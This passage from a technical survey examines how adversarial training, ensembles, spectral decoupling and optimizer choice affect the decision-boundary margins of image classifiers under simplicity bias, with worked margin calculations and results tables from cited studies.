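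The remaining errors also leave little to gain from using the photograph. The digit alone allows a margin above 0.3, so the last one or two per cent of errors reflect how well the network learned the digit, and a better digit classifier could correct them. The photograph would help only by correcting the cases where the digit fails under attack, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can perturb both halves at full strength.

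A different experiment could make the photograph matter to the margin. One option is an $\ell_2$ budget, which the attacker would have to divide between the two halves of the image. Another is to reduce the digit's contrast tenfold. This would lower its guaranteed $\ell_\infty$ margin to about 0.04, below the 0.11 that the photograph allows, so a classifier that ignored the photograph would lose margin.

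### Strong, sparse features and weak, dense ones

Ordinary training can also place the boundary badly when all the features are equally simple. Suppose one coordinate equals the label and 100 others each equal a tenth of the label, so a single threshold on any one coordinate predicts the label. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the linear classifier with the largest $\ell_2$ margin, which weights every coordinate in proportion to its size.

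| Classifier | $\ell_2$ margin | $\ell_\infty$ margin |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 coordinates, weighted by size | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Strong coordinate only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, using more features increases the $\ell_2$ margin but cuts the $\ell_\infty$ margin to less than a fifth of its original size. Adversarial training in $\ell_\infty$ corrects this. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the output margin of a linear classifier by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so a coordinate with values $\pm g_i$ contributes $|w_i|(g_i - \varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, each unit of weight adds 0.7 to the output margin on the strong coordinate but subtracts 0.2 on a weak one, so training removes the weak coordinates.

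Li and Li prove a nonlinear version of this result. Their inputs consist of many patches. Each class has a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in most of them. Each feature is a single direction, so the two are equally simple when simplicity is measured by the number of linear pieces. The network is convolutional, with two layers and a smoothed ReLU that is cubic near zero and linear further out.

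Early in ordinary training, a unit's weight $A$ on the robust feature and its weight $B$ on the non-robust feature grow according to

$$\Delta A \propto A^2 \sum_p \alpha_p^3, \qquad \Delta B \propto B^2 \sum_p \beta_p^3$$

where $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ are the strengths of the features in the patches that contain them. Their simulation used one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. Growth proportional to the square of the weight turns a modest lead into a decisive one. By the time $B$ is large enough to fit the labels, $A$ has barely moved, and the gradient that would have increased it vanishes. Li and Li prove that the trained network classifies new data almost perfectly, and that a perturbation replacing one class's non-robust feature with another's fools it on almost every input.

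Adversarial training starts in the same way, and then the attack begins to cancel the non-robust feature. The simulation used a budget of 1.2, which is between the strengths of the non-robust and robust features. At full strength, the attack removes the growth term for $B$ and multiplies the one for $A$ by $(1 - 1.2/2)^3 = 0.064$. The robust feature keeps growing slowly and eventually dominates. Robust accuracy stayed at zero for about 150 passes through the data and then began to rise. By the theorem, the final network withstands all perturbations within the budget on almost all new inputs.

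In this model, the attack makes the network switch to another feature, which did not happen on AdvMS-(5,7). Two differences may explain this. The robust feature here is a single direction, which a network can learn gradually, whereas a 7-slab has six thresholds. The attack is also weaker at the start. Li and Li use a single step whose length is proportional to the gradient and capped by the budget, so the perturbations are tiny while the weights are small, which acts as a warm-up. PGD as usually implemented takes steps of fixed length and attacks at full strength from the first batch.

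Li and Li also tested the idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. To separate the two kinds of feature, they generated images that produce the same internal activations as real images in an already trained network. They used an ordinarily trained network to generate the non-robust set and an adversarially trained one to generate the robust set. New networks given ordinary training learned mainly to classify the non-robust set, while adversarial training improved accuracy on the robust set and limited it on the non-robust set.

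This is partly circular, since the robust set contains by construction whatever adversarial training finds. It shows that adversarially trained networks learn similar features, but gives little evidence of how simple those features are. The theory covers only two-layer networks and a one-step attack, and Li and Li leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks to future work.

### More features or fewer?

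On AdvMS-(5,7), a robust network needs more features than a fragile one, but in the linear example with an $\ell_\infty$ budget it needs fewer. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) measured whether adversarial training increases or reduces the number of features in image networks. It tested the idea that networks are vulnerable because they pack more features into a layer than it has neurons, so that the features overlap and interfere. On that view, adversarial training should always reduce the number of features.

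They estimated the number with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the total activation that falls on direction $i$, the effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

With ten directions, $F$ is 10 when all are equally active and close to 1 when one carries nearly all the activation.

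They trained networks of several types and widths with PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The direction of the effect depended on how hard the task was relative to the size of the network:

- **Task difficulty.** With two classes, the effective number of features rose to as much as twice its starting value. With ten classes it fell by up to 60 per cent, most strongly in early layers. Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two small datasets, shifted the effect further towards reduction.
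- **Network size.** One-layer networks with 8 units or filters lost features on every task, and those with 512 units or 64 filters gained them even with ten classes.
- **Depth.** In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features while the late layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in the late layers disappeared when they reduced the network to a quarter of its width.

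Some results did not fit the pattern. With three classes, a budget of 0.1 often increased the number of features, while a budget of 0.3 reduced it below its starting value. Two-class fully connected networks sometimes had fewer features than three-class ones, and the trends were weaker for fully connected networks than for convolutional networks.

MNIST-CIFAR has two classes, and the networks trained on it were large, which are the conditions under which the effective number of features grew. Yet the adversarially trained networks still classified by the digit. Both findings can hold because the additional features may all describe strokes of the digit. The count does not distinguish features of the digit from features of the photograph, or simple features from complex ones.

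Bereska and colleagues advise using the feature count only to compare networks measured in the same way, because it depends on the autoencoder's settings. They observed robustness and feature counts changing together but caution that they have not shown that either causes the other. They propose training a single autoencoder on an ordinary network and its adversarially trained counterpart to find out whether the robust network adds new features to the old ones or replaces them.

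## How far does ensembling widen the margin?

An ensemble averages the outputs of several trained models. Engineers use ensembles mainly to raise accuracy, but averaging can also move the decision boundary away from the data. This depends on how much the models rely on different features, and simplicity bias tends to make ordinary networks rely on the same feature.

### What averaging does to the boundary

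Suppose every ensemble member scores a point by the linear coordinate of LMS-5, with $f_j(x) = a_j(x_1 - t_j)$ and $a_j > 0$. The average of these scores is zero at a weighted mean of the thresholds $t_j$. If all the thresholds are at zero, the ensemble's boundary is also at zero, and the margin is 0.10 regardless of the number of members.

If the thresholds are −0.06, 0.01 and 0.08 and the slopes are equal, the members have margins of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.02. The ensemble's threshold is 0.01, so its margin is 0.09. Averaging can correct a badly placed boundary, but it cannot raise the margin above 0.10, the largest margin possible on the linear coordinate.

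Now suppose that $m$ members use $m$ different coordinates. Each coordinate separates the classes linearly, and every example lies at least $g$ from the threshold. Member $j$ computes $f_j(x) = x_j$, and the ensemble computes

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m x_j.$$

Every example has an output margin of at least $g$, and a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $t$ changes $F$ by at most $t/\sqrt{m}$. The input-space margin is therefore $g\sqrt{m}$. If the members vote instead of averaging their scores, an attacker only has to flip more than half of them, which takes a perturbation of length $g\sqrt{(m+1)/2}$ when $m$ is odd. With $g = 0.1$ the $\ell_2$ margins are:

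| Members | Same coordinate | Different coordinates, averaged scores | Different coordinates, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 49 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The averaged figures also hold for slab coordinates if each member scores a point by its signed distance to the nearest threshold.

Members rarely meet these conditions exactly. If one of four members produces scores ten times as large as the others, it dominates the average, and the margin is 0.13 instead of 0.20. Overlap between members also reduces the gain. For linear members whose weight vectors have length 1 and cosine $\rho$ with one another, the guaranteed margin is

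$$g\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}}.$$

With ten members, the guaranteed margin is 0.32 at $\rho = 0$, 0.13 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.105 at $\rho = 0.9$. At $\rho = 0.5$ it never exceeds 0.14, however many members are added.

Averaging can narrow the margin when the members' margins differ. If the linear coordinate of LMS-5 is ten times as wide, a member that uses it has a margin of 1.0. Averaging it equally with a member that uses one slab lowers the margin to $(1.0 + 0.1)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.78$.

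The risk is greater in $\ell_\infty$, where an attacker can push every coordinate at full strength. When the members use separate inputs and have equally steep scores, the guaranteed $\ell_\infty$ margin of the ensemble is the mean of the members' margins. On MNIST-CIFAR, a classifier that uses only the digit can have a guaranteed margin of about 0.37, and one that uses only the photograph about 0.11, so an ensemble that averages the two has a guaranteed margin of 0.24.

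### Ordinary ensembles on the slab datasets

In 2020, Shah and colleagues tested ensembles of independently trained, fully connected networks. They kept the training sets small enough for single networks to overfit, so that an ensemble could do better.

| Dataset | Single network | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-5 (50 equally simple slabs) | about 75% | about 90% | about 95% |
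| Noisy LMS-7, with half the examples uninformative on the linear coordinate | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The single networks reach 75 per cent for different reasons on the two datasets. On MS-5 they have too little data to learn the slabs properly. On Noisy LMS-7 they reach the highest accuracy possible with the linear coordinate alone, which classifies half the examples correctly and is no better than guessing on the rest. Every network relies on that coordinate, as in the earlier experiments with 10 per cent noise, so they all misclassify the same points and averaging corrects none of them.

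On MS-5, the gains are about what independent errors would produce. If five networks each classified 75 per cent of points correctly and erred independently, a majority vote would be right on 90 per cent. With ten networks, and ties broken at random, the figure would be 95 per cent. Shah and colleagues attribute the gains to the random starting weights, which lead different networks to rely on different slabs. We cannot confirm this explanation from accuracy alone, because networks that use the same slabs could also make independent errors if they overfit in different ways.

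These runs measured test accuracy. Shah and colleagues did not attack the ensembles or measure their distance to the boundary, so any conclusion about margins is an inference from the geometry:

- **MS-5.** If each of ten networks used a different slab, the ensemble could keep the points that all its members classify correctly up to 0.32 from the boundary. A single slab allows 0.10 and all 50 allow 0.71. If each network picked one slab at random, it would take about 225 networks on average before every slab was in use.
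- **Noisy LMS-7.** All the members threshold the same coordinate, so averaging should leave the boundary almost where it was. The same should hold for ensembles trained on LMS-5 or MNIST-CIFAR, where the networks also share one feature.

Ordinary ensembles therefore seem able to combine equally simple features, but not to add complex features to a simpler one. Shah and colleagues suggest that in practice, too, ensembles may improve accuracy by combining simple, noisy features such as colour and texture, without learning complex ones such as shape.

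### Training a second network on what the first ignored

If independent training does not produce different features, the training procedure can enforce the difference. Morwani and colleagues do this with a method they call OrthoP, for orthogonal projection:

1. Train a network $f$ with one hidden layer on the data.
2. Find the few input directions that dominate its first-layer weights, using principal component analysis.
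3. Remove these directions from every input and train a second network, $f_{\text{proj}}$, on what remains.
4. Average the scores of the two networks.

The method is based on a theorem about data whose coordinates are independent given the label. Only one coordinate separates the classes linearly, and every example is at least 1 from the threshold. If training converges, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up using only that coordinate. Morwani and colleagues then show that the second network uses only the other coordinates, which follows directly from step 3 because that step deletes the linear coordinate from the input.

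How much margin this adds depends on how many of the remaining features the second network uses. On LMS-5, removing the linear coordinate leaves 49 equally simple slabs. If the second network used one of them, the two-member ensemble would have a margin of 0.14, compared with 0.10 for the first network alone. If it used all 49, the ensemble's margin could be close to 0.71. Morwani and colleagues did not run this experiment, and the theorem does not determine which slabs the second network would use.

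The experiments used a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a small network on its 2,048 output features. They compared the pair $f$ and $f_{\text{proj}}$ with a pair of independently trained networks on two measures. The first, mistake diversity, is the percentage of the more accurate network's errors that the other network does not make. The second is the correlation between the two networks' scores within a class.

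| Dataset | Mistake diversity, independent | Mistake diversity, OrthoP | Score correlation, independent | Score correlation, OrthoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 3.9% | 21.2% | 99.9% | 90.9% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 6.6% | 11.4% | 99.3% | 91.0% |
| Waterbirds | 2.9% | 14.5% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.0% | 5.6% | 99.8% | 78.7% |

Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet. The independent networks are nearly copies of each other, which agrees with the result on Noisy LMS-7. OrthoP makes the networks differ, but much less than the theorem suggests, because the theorem implies that their scores are uncorrelated within a class. Averaging two scores with a correlation of 0.91 reduces their spread within a class by only about 2 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for uncorrelated scores. The mistake diversity on MNIST-CIFAR is also uncertain, with a mean of 5.6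 points and a standard deviation of 7.9.

Morwani and colleagues then added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the ResNet-50 features and plotted the accuracy of both kinds of ensemble. The OrthoP ensemble stayed accurate at noise levels where the ensemble of independent networks lost much more accuracy.

This does not show adversarial robustness, because random noise mostly points in harmless directions. In 2,048 dimensions, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate has a length of about $45\sigma$. If the boundary is flat, only the noise component perpendicular to it can change the label, and that component has standard deviation $\sigma$. A point $2.3\sigma$ from the boundary therefore keeps its label under 99 per cent of noise samples, although an attacker could flip the label with a perturbation one nineteenth as long as the noise.

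Averaging $m$ linear members that use perpendicular directions widens the margin by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ and reduces the effect of random noise by the same factor. In this ideal case, an ensemble that resists noise better also has a wider margin. This need not hold for a curved boundary, which can come close to a point in a few directions that random noise almost never hits.

The noise is also added after the ResNet-50. An attacker who changes pixels can exploit this frozen network, whose output both ensemble members share, and a small perturbation may change its features a lot.

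### Penalizing aligned gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many models at once and add a penalty that makes them respond to different parts of the input. The objective is

$$\sum_i \text{loss}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} \sum_k \nabla f_i(x_k) \cdot \nabla f_j(x_k),$$

where $\nabla f_i(x_k)$ is the gradient of model $i$'s highest score with respect to training input $x_k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For linear models with weight vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine $\rho$ in the margin formula above, so the penalty acts directly on the overlap that limits an ensemble's margin.

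They tested it on an extension of MNIST-CIFAR in which each image has four blocks, one each from MNIST, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. All four blocks predict the label in training. Each test set randomizes three of the blocks, so a model scores above 50 per cent only if it uses the fourth. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in the collection on each test set.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
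|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, only this block predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 models, different random starts | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

Without the penalty, all 32 random starts led to models that used only the digit. With it, each of the other blocks was used by some models, and a model typically did well on only one test set.

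The $\sqrt{m}$ calculation requires members that specialize in this way. But Teney and colleagues train a collection of models in order to pick one, using extra information about which feature is the right one, rather than to build an ensemble. A model that switches to using only the photograph has whatever margin the photograph allows. Only a combination of the models could get its margin from several blocks. An equal average might still favour the simple blocks, because more of the models relied on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on the other blocks.

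Teney and colleagues averaged their models on two datasets of photographs and drawings, and measured accuracy on unfamiliar scenes or styles. On a set of human activities, averaging 64 models trained with the penalty gave 66.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.1 per cent for an ordinary ensemble. On art paintings, in a test of unfamiliar styles, both ensembles reached 84.6 per cent. Teney and colleagues left any benefit against adversarial attacks to future work.

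### Ensembles designed to resist attacks

Adversarial robustness researchers had already tried similar penalties, mainly against transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it on another. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) penalizes ensemble members whose loss gradients point in similar directions, to shrink the set of perturbations that fool several members at once.

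*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) instead makes the members agree on the right class but disagree about the wrong ones. This requires at least three classes, so it could not be used on the slab datasets or MNIST-CIFAR. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) scores a whole ensemble by the misalignment of its members' gradients and reports that the score correlates with robustness.

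Misaligned gradients at the data points do not guarantee a wide margin, because a gradient describes the score only very close to a point. If the gradients change direction quickly, members that respond to different directions at $x$ may respond to the same one a short distance away. According to *LOTOS* (2024), a 2021 study showed that the gradients also have to change slowly as the input moves, and its training method outperformed earlier ones by encouraging this.

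Boosting instead trains the members one after another, each on the examples that the ensemble so far gets wrong. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends this method to perturbed examples. Its "margin" is the share of members that vote for the correct class minus the largest share for any other class, at the worst perturbation within the budget $\varepsilon$. If this vote gap is positive at every training point, each point is at least $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. A larger gap means a clearer majority within the budget but does not guarantee a greater distance.

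Zhang and colleagues prove that an ensemble with the largest vote gap classifies every perturbed training example correctly if and only if, for every possible weighting of those examples, some available member does at least slightly better than guessing. The individual members therefore don't need to be robust.

LMS-5 shows how weak this condition is. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3 can push at most nine of the 50 coordinates to a threshold, because $9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.3^2$. At least 41 coordinates still give the right answer on any perturbed example, so for any weighting of the examples, some single-coordinate rule is right on at least 82 per cent of them by weight, although no such rule has a margin above 0.1. Boosting also favours later members that use the slabs, because the first members misclassify examples on which the linear coordinate is misleading. But the theorem only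 requires that suitable members exist, and gradient descent would still have to find them.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues train each new network on perturbations that fool the current ensemble, including the new network itself. They tested ensembles of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255:

| Model | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
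| Boosting, after one network | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| Boosting, after five networks | 86.2% | 54.4% |
| Five networks trained jointly | 82.6% | 51.7% |
| One deeper network (ResNet-152) | 82.7% | 52.3% |

Four additional networks raised the share of images that withstood the attack by 2.5 points. Five networks trained jointly did no better than one, so extra size does not explain the gain. Diversity from random initialization does not explain it either, because starting each network from random weights gave 54.1 per cent after five rounds, slightly less than starting it from its predecessor's weights.

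### Stronger attacks and recent results

Zhang and colleagues write that stronger attacks defeated many earlier ensemble defences, and they broke another with an attack designed for it. In 2022 they considered building robust ensembles a largely unsolved problem.

A likely reason is that penalties on gradients can hamper the attack without moving the boundary. PGD follows the gradient of the averaged score. If the members' gradients cancel or change quickly, it may miss a nearby boundary. A test with transferred perturbations is weaker still, because the attacker never optimizes against the ensemble as a whole.

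The choice of attack can change measured accuracy by more than boosting improves it. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GAIR, a single-network defence, kept 59.0 per cent accuracy under PGD but only 44.0 per cent under AutoAttack. The boosted ensembles may have had a smaller drop, since their training included attacks on the whole ensemble.

Some recent theory assumes that ensemble members are diverse, but simplicity bias prevents this diversity. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies sets of models that fit the data about equally well. It proves that if members fail independently on a perturbation, the probability of a majority vote failing decreases exponentially with the number of members. For example, if 25 members each failed independently on a quarter of inputs, their majority vote would fail on about 0.3 per cent.

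The theorem concerns perturbations computed against one model. On Noisy LMS-7, the ensemble's members failed on the same points even without an attacker. An attacker who targets the whole ensemble looks for perturbations that make its members fail together. A second theorem in the paper allows for correlated failures, but the protection still depends on the members being diverse.

Recent experiments mostly combine ensembles with adversarial training. *Learning from Peers* (2025) trains several small ResNets together on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the four-network version, examples on which two networks disagree get more weight in training the other two. Moving from three networks to four improved robustness but required significantly more computation. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes other methods that save time by training against faster but weaker attacks, which makes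 it even more important to test them against a strong attack.

*CEAR* (2026) diversifies the ensemble's members during training and smooths their decision boundaries. On CIFAR-10, transferred perturbations of $\ell_\infty$ size 0.03 succeeded against it 46 per cent of the time, compared with 60 and 97 per cent for two earlier defences, SWEEN and RandSmooth. Each success means that the image lies within 0.03 of the boundary, so nearly half of the attacked images are still that close even with this ensemble. The true share may be higher, because attacking the ensemble directly could find boundaries that transferred perturbations miss.

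## Do other changes to training widen the margin?

Adversarial training needs more computation to run the attack, and ensembles need more for the additional networks. Other proposals keep a single network and unperturbed examples, and change the loss, the optimizer or the starting weights. Most experiments on these proposals examine which features a network uses, and only a few estimate how far the decision boundary lies from the data.

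### Changing the loss

Pezeshki and colleagues, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), attribute the neglect of complex features to the way a feature that already fits the labels shrinks the gradient for the others under the logistic loss.

The effect already appears in a linear classifier with two features. Suppose $y x_1 = s_1$ and $y x_2 = s_2$ for every example, and the score is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Feature $j$ contributes $z_j = s_j w_j$ to the output margin $q = z_1 + z_2$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the contributions grow according to

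$$\frac{dz_j}{dt} = \frac{s_j^2}{1+e^{q}}.$$

The factor $1/(1+e^q)$ couples the two features, because it shrinks for both as soon as either one raises $q$. Starting from zero weights, the contributions keep the ratio $s_1^2 : s_2^2$. When the loss reaches 0.01, $q$ is about 4.6, and the second feature has contributed

$$z_2 = 4.6\,\frac{s_2^2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}.$$

The second feature would contribute 4.6 by itself. It contributes 2.3 when paired with an equally strong feature, and 0.05 when paired with one ten times as strong.

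But this starvation doesn't reduce the margin, because the weights end up proportional to $s_1$ and $s_2$, which gives the linear classifier with the largest $\ell_2$ margin. Starvation reduces the margin only when the classes lie far apart along a feature that is slow to learn, as with the slabs.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version for very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in the weights. Let $K_{ij}$ measure how much a gradient step on example $j$ raises the output margin of example $i$. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the output margins at the end of training satisfy

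$$q_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j K_{ij}\,\alpha_j, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{q_i}},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the pull that example $i$ still exerts on the weights. If two examples share a strong feature, training on one raises the output margin of the other. The second example then pulls less, and a weak feature that only it contains receives less training.

Their theorem covers two features that are slightly mixed across the examples, and shows that the network's response to the weaker feature falls as the stronger one grows. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, a mixing of 0.2 and a weak feature with a squared strength of 10, the response to the weak feature falls from 1.27 to 0.56 when the squared strength of the other feature rises from 10 to 1,000.

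Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the score itself:

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-y f(x)}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$$

The equation for the output margins becomes $q_i = \alpha_i/\lambda$. The matrix $K$ drops out, so each example's margin no longer depends on the other examples, and all of them reach the same value, about 3.4 at $\lambda = 0.01$. The network can no longer give very large scores to examples in which the strong feature is prominent and small ones to the rest, so it has to use other features to make up the difference. In the two-feature example above, the penalty does not change the balance between the features, because all the examples already have the same output margin.

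### Does spectral decoupling move the boundary?

Pezeshki and colleagues first tested the penalty on two interleaved crescents of two-dimensional points, one per class, using a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 500 units. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When a small shift made the classes linearly separable by a gap of 0.1, the network separated them along the horizontal axis alone, and its boundary ran very close to the points.

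Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and Adam did not bring the curve back. Spectral decoupling did, and the boundary is visibly farther from the data in a plot averaged over ten runs. This is direct evidence about the input-space margin, although the paper gives no numerical value for it.

For photographs, they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR and estimated the margin as the size of the perturbation that a PGD attack needed to change the prediction. On cats against dogs, the network trained with the penalty misclassified far fewer images at a given perturbation size. They also report accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.05:

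| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, with penalty | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.2% | 70.5% | 14.3% | 24.9% |

These gains are large for a method that never trains on perturbed images, and clean accuracy does not fall. Their size is hard to judge, partly because the results table gives the perturbation budget without a norm. In $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 would be a larger budget than the 8/255 at which the adversarially trained and boosted ensembles of Zhang and colleagues kept 54 per cent accuracy. In $\ell_2$, it would allow an average change of only about 0.001 per pixel value.

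The penalty could also make PGD a poor test of the margin. On LMS-5, a network could give every example a score of 3.4 or −3.4 by using only the linear coordinate. Its score would be flat wherever there are data and rise steeply across the gap between the classes, and a function with only two bends can do this.

This network would satisfy the penalty perfectly and still have a margin of 0.10. Because its score is flat at the data points, a PGD attack starting from one of them would have no gradient to follow, and the network would look robust. It is unknown whether the CIFAR networks have such plateaus. A gradient-free attack, such as the one in AutoAttack, would help to find out.

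Two further experiments measure which features a network uses, but not its margin. In the first, a network learns to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. The digit's colour agrees with the label in 80 or 90 per cent of the training images, but in only 10 per cent of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7 per cent test accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4 per cent. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0 per cent.

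The network trained with the penalty still used the colour. Shown coloured images without a digit, it followed the colour as closely as the ordinary network, with 9.4 per cent accuracy for both, but it was less confident. When a digit was present, the digit could outweigh the colour. A wider margin would require using both features, but Pezeshki and colleagues did not test these networks with adversarial attacks. They also tuned all the methods on the test distribution, which a practitioner could not do.

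The second experiment classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, using a training set in which 0.85 per cent of the images showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent. These results required a modified penalty with four settings, tuned separately for the two classes.

### Changing the optimizer

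Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Sign gradient descent uses only the gradient's sign, so every weight moves by the same amount. Adam does the same when its two momentum parameters, which control how long past gradients affect its updates, are set to zero.

In the proof about LSN, the slab weight hardly grows because its gradient is tiny compared with that of the linear weight. This reason doesn't apply under sign gradient descent, which changes a weight by the same amount whether its gradient is tiny or large.

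In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove versions of this idea. Their data, modelled on the slab datasets, consist of three Gaussian clusters. The negative examples form one cluster on the left, at height 0, and the positive examples form two on the right, one above that height and one below. The horizontal coordinate therefore serves as the linear feature, and the vertical one is a 3-slab with blurred edges.

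They assume:

- a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, no bias terms and fixed output weights of +1 or −1;
- two input dimensions, the same spread in both, and clusters sufficiently far apart relative to that spread;
- an unlimited supply of examples;
- a linear loss, $-y f(x)$, under which every example pulls on the weights with the same force throughout training.

Under these assumptions, gradient descent with infinitely small steps turns every unit towards the horizontal axis, and the boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$. Sign gradient descent from small starting weights ends with three groups of units, pointing left, diagonally up to the right and diagonally down to the right. The slab weight of a unit with a positive output weight keeps growing in its initial direction. With sign gradient descent, the boundary of a very wide network is $3x_1 + |x_2| = 0$, which bends around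 the negative cluster.

Gradient starvation cannot explain the first result, because under a linear loss every example keeps contributing to the gradient, however well the network already classifies it. Gradient descent can therefore neglect the slab just because the slab's gradient is weaker.

The theorems give the boundaries, so we can calculate the margins. In one of the experiments, the positive clusters are centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3) and the negative one at (−0.375, 0). Gaussian clusters have no sharp edge, so the distances here are from the boundary to the nearest cluster centre:

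| Boundary | Distance to nearest centre |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, $x_1 = 0$ | 0.225 |
| Sign gradient descent, $3x_1 + \lvert x_2\rvert = 0$ | 0.31 |
| Best flat boundary, $x_1 = -0.075$ | 0.30 |
| Best boundary using both coordinates, $2x_1 + \lvert x_2\rvert = 0$ | 0.34 |

Sign gradient descent widens the margin by more than a third and brings it close to the best value, but most of the difference comes from the missing bias terms. With bias terms, a flat boundary could move left and reach a margin of 0.30 without using the slab. The three centres have the same arrangement as the LSN points, scaled down and shifted left, and the slab again adds at most 12 per cent to the margin.

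With a spread of 0.1, the flat boundary misclassifies about 0.62 per cent of points and the bent one about 0.07 per cent. The difference of 0.55 points equals the gap in test accuracy that Vasudeva and colleagues measured between gradient descent and Adam. When they trained on 5,000 examples with the logistic loss, Adam still found a bent boundary, and its accuracy was 0.32 points higher.

Using more features does not always widen the margin. For linear classifiers on separable data, earlier work proved that Adam approaches the solution whose largest weight is smallest, whereas gradient descent approaches the one with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. Adam therefore maximizes the distance to the boundary in the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates.

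In the earlier example with one strong coordinate and 100 coordinates a tenth as strong, Adam would weight all 101 equally. It would rely more on the weak features than gradient descent does, but its $\ell_2$ margin would be 1.09 instead of 1.41, and its $\ell_\infty$ margin 0.11 instead of 0.18.

### Adam on images and text

Only one of the experiments with real data reports a margin. Vasudeva and colleagues put a coloured patch of 2 by 2 pixels in the corner of MNIST digits, red for the digit 0 and green for the digits 1 and 2. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the two classes apart, using either Adam or SGD, and swapped the colours in the test images. The network trained with Adam classified 86 per cent of these images correctly, and the one trained with SGD 66.6 per cent. A linear classifier gave the same prediction as the SGD network on 95.5 per cent of the test images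 and as the Adam network on 84 per cent.

They also plotted the margins of the training images, which are generally larger for Adam. They give no summary figures with the plot, and in describing it they do not specify whether "margin" means the distance to the boundary or the output margin. If it means the output margin, the larger values could simply reflect larger weights.

If the patches are pure red and pure green, swapping their colours changes eight values by 1, for an $\ell_2$ length of 2.8, which is not a small perturbation. If the swap changes an image's predicted label, the image is within 2.8 of the boundary, but the swap does not show how much closer the boundary might be.

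The other comparisons measure only accuracy, usually worst-group accuracy. In the Boolean task, the label depends on eight of the 50 input bits, and one other bit agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time.

| Task | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, digit right 95% of the time | Worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, digit right 99% of the time | Worst group | 0.0% | 0.2% |
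| Boolean task | Average | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | Worst group | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | Worst group | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Worst group | 43.7% | 69.6% |

Vasudeva and colleagues say Adam's worst-group accuracy is significantly better on the last four datasets. The figures support this for the two text datasets, but on the two photograph datasets the differences are smaller than the reported spread between runs.

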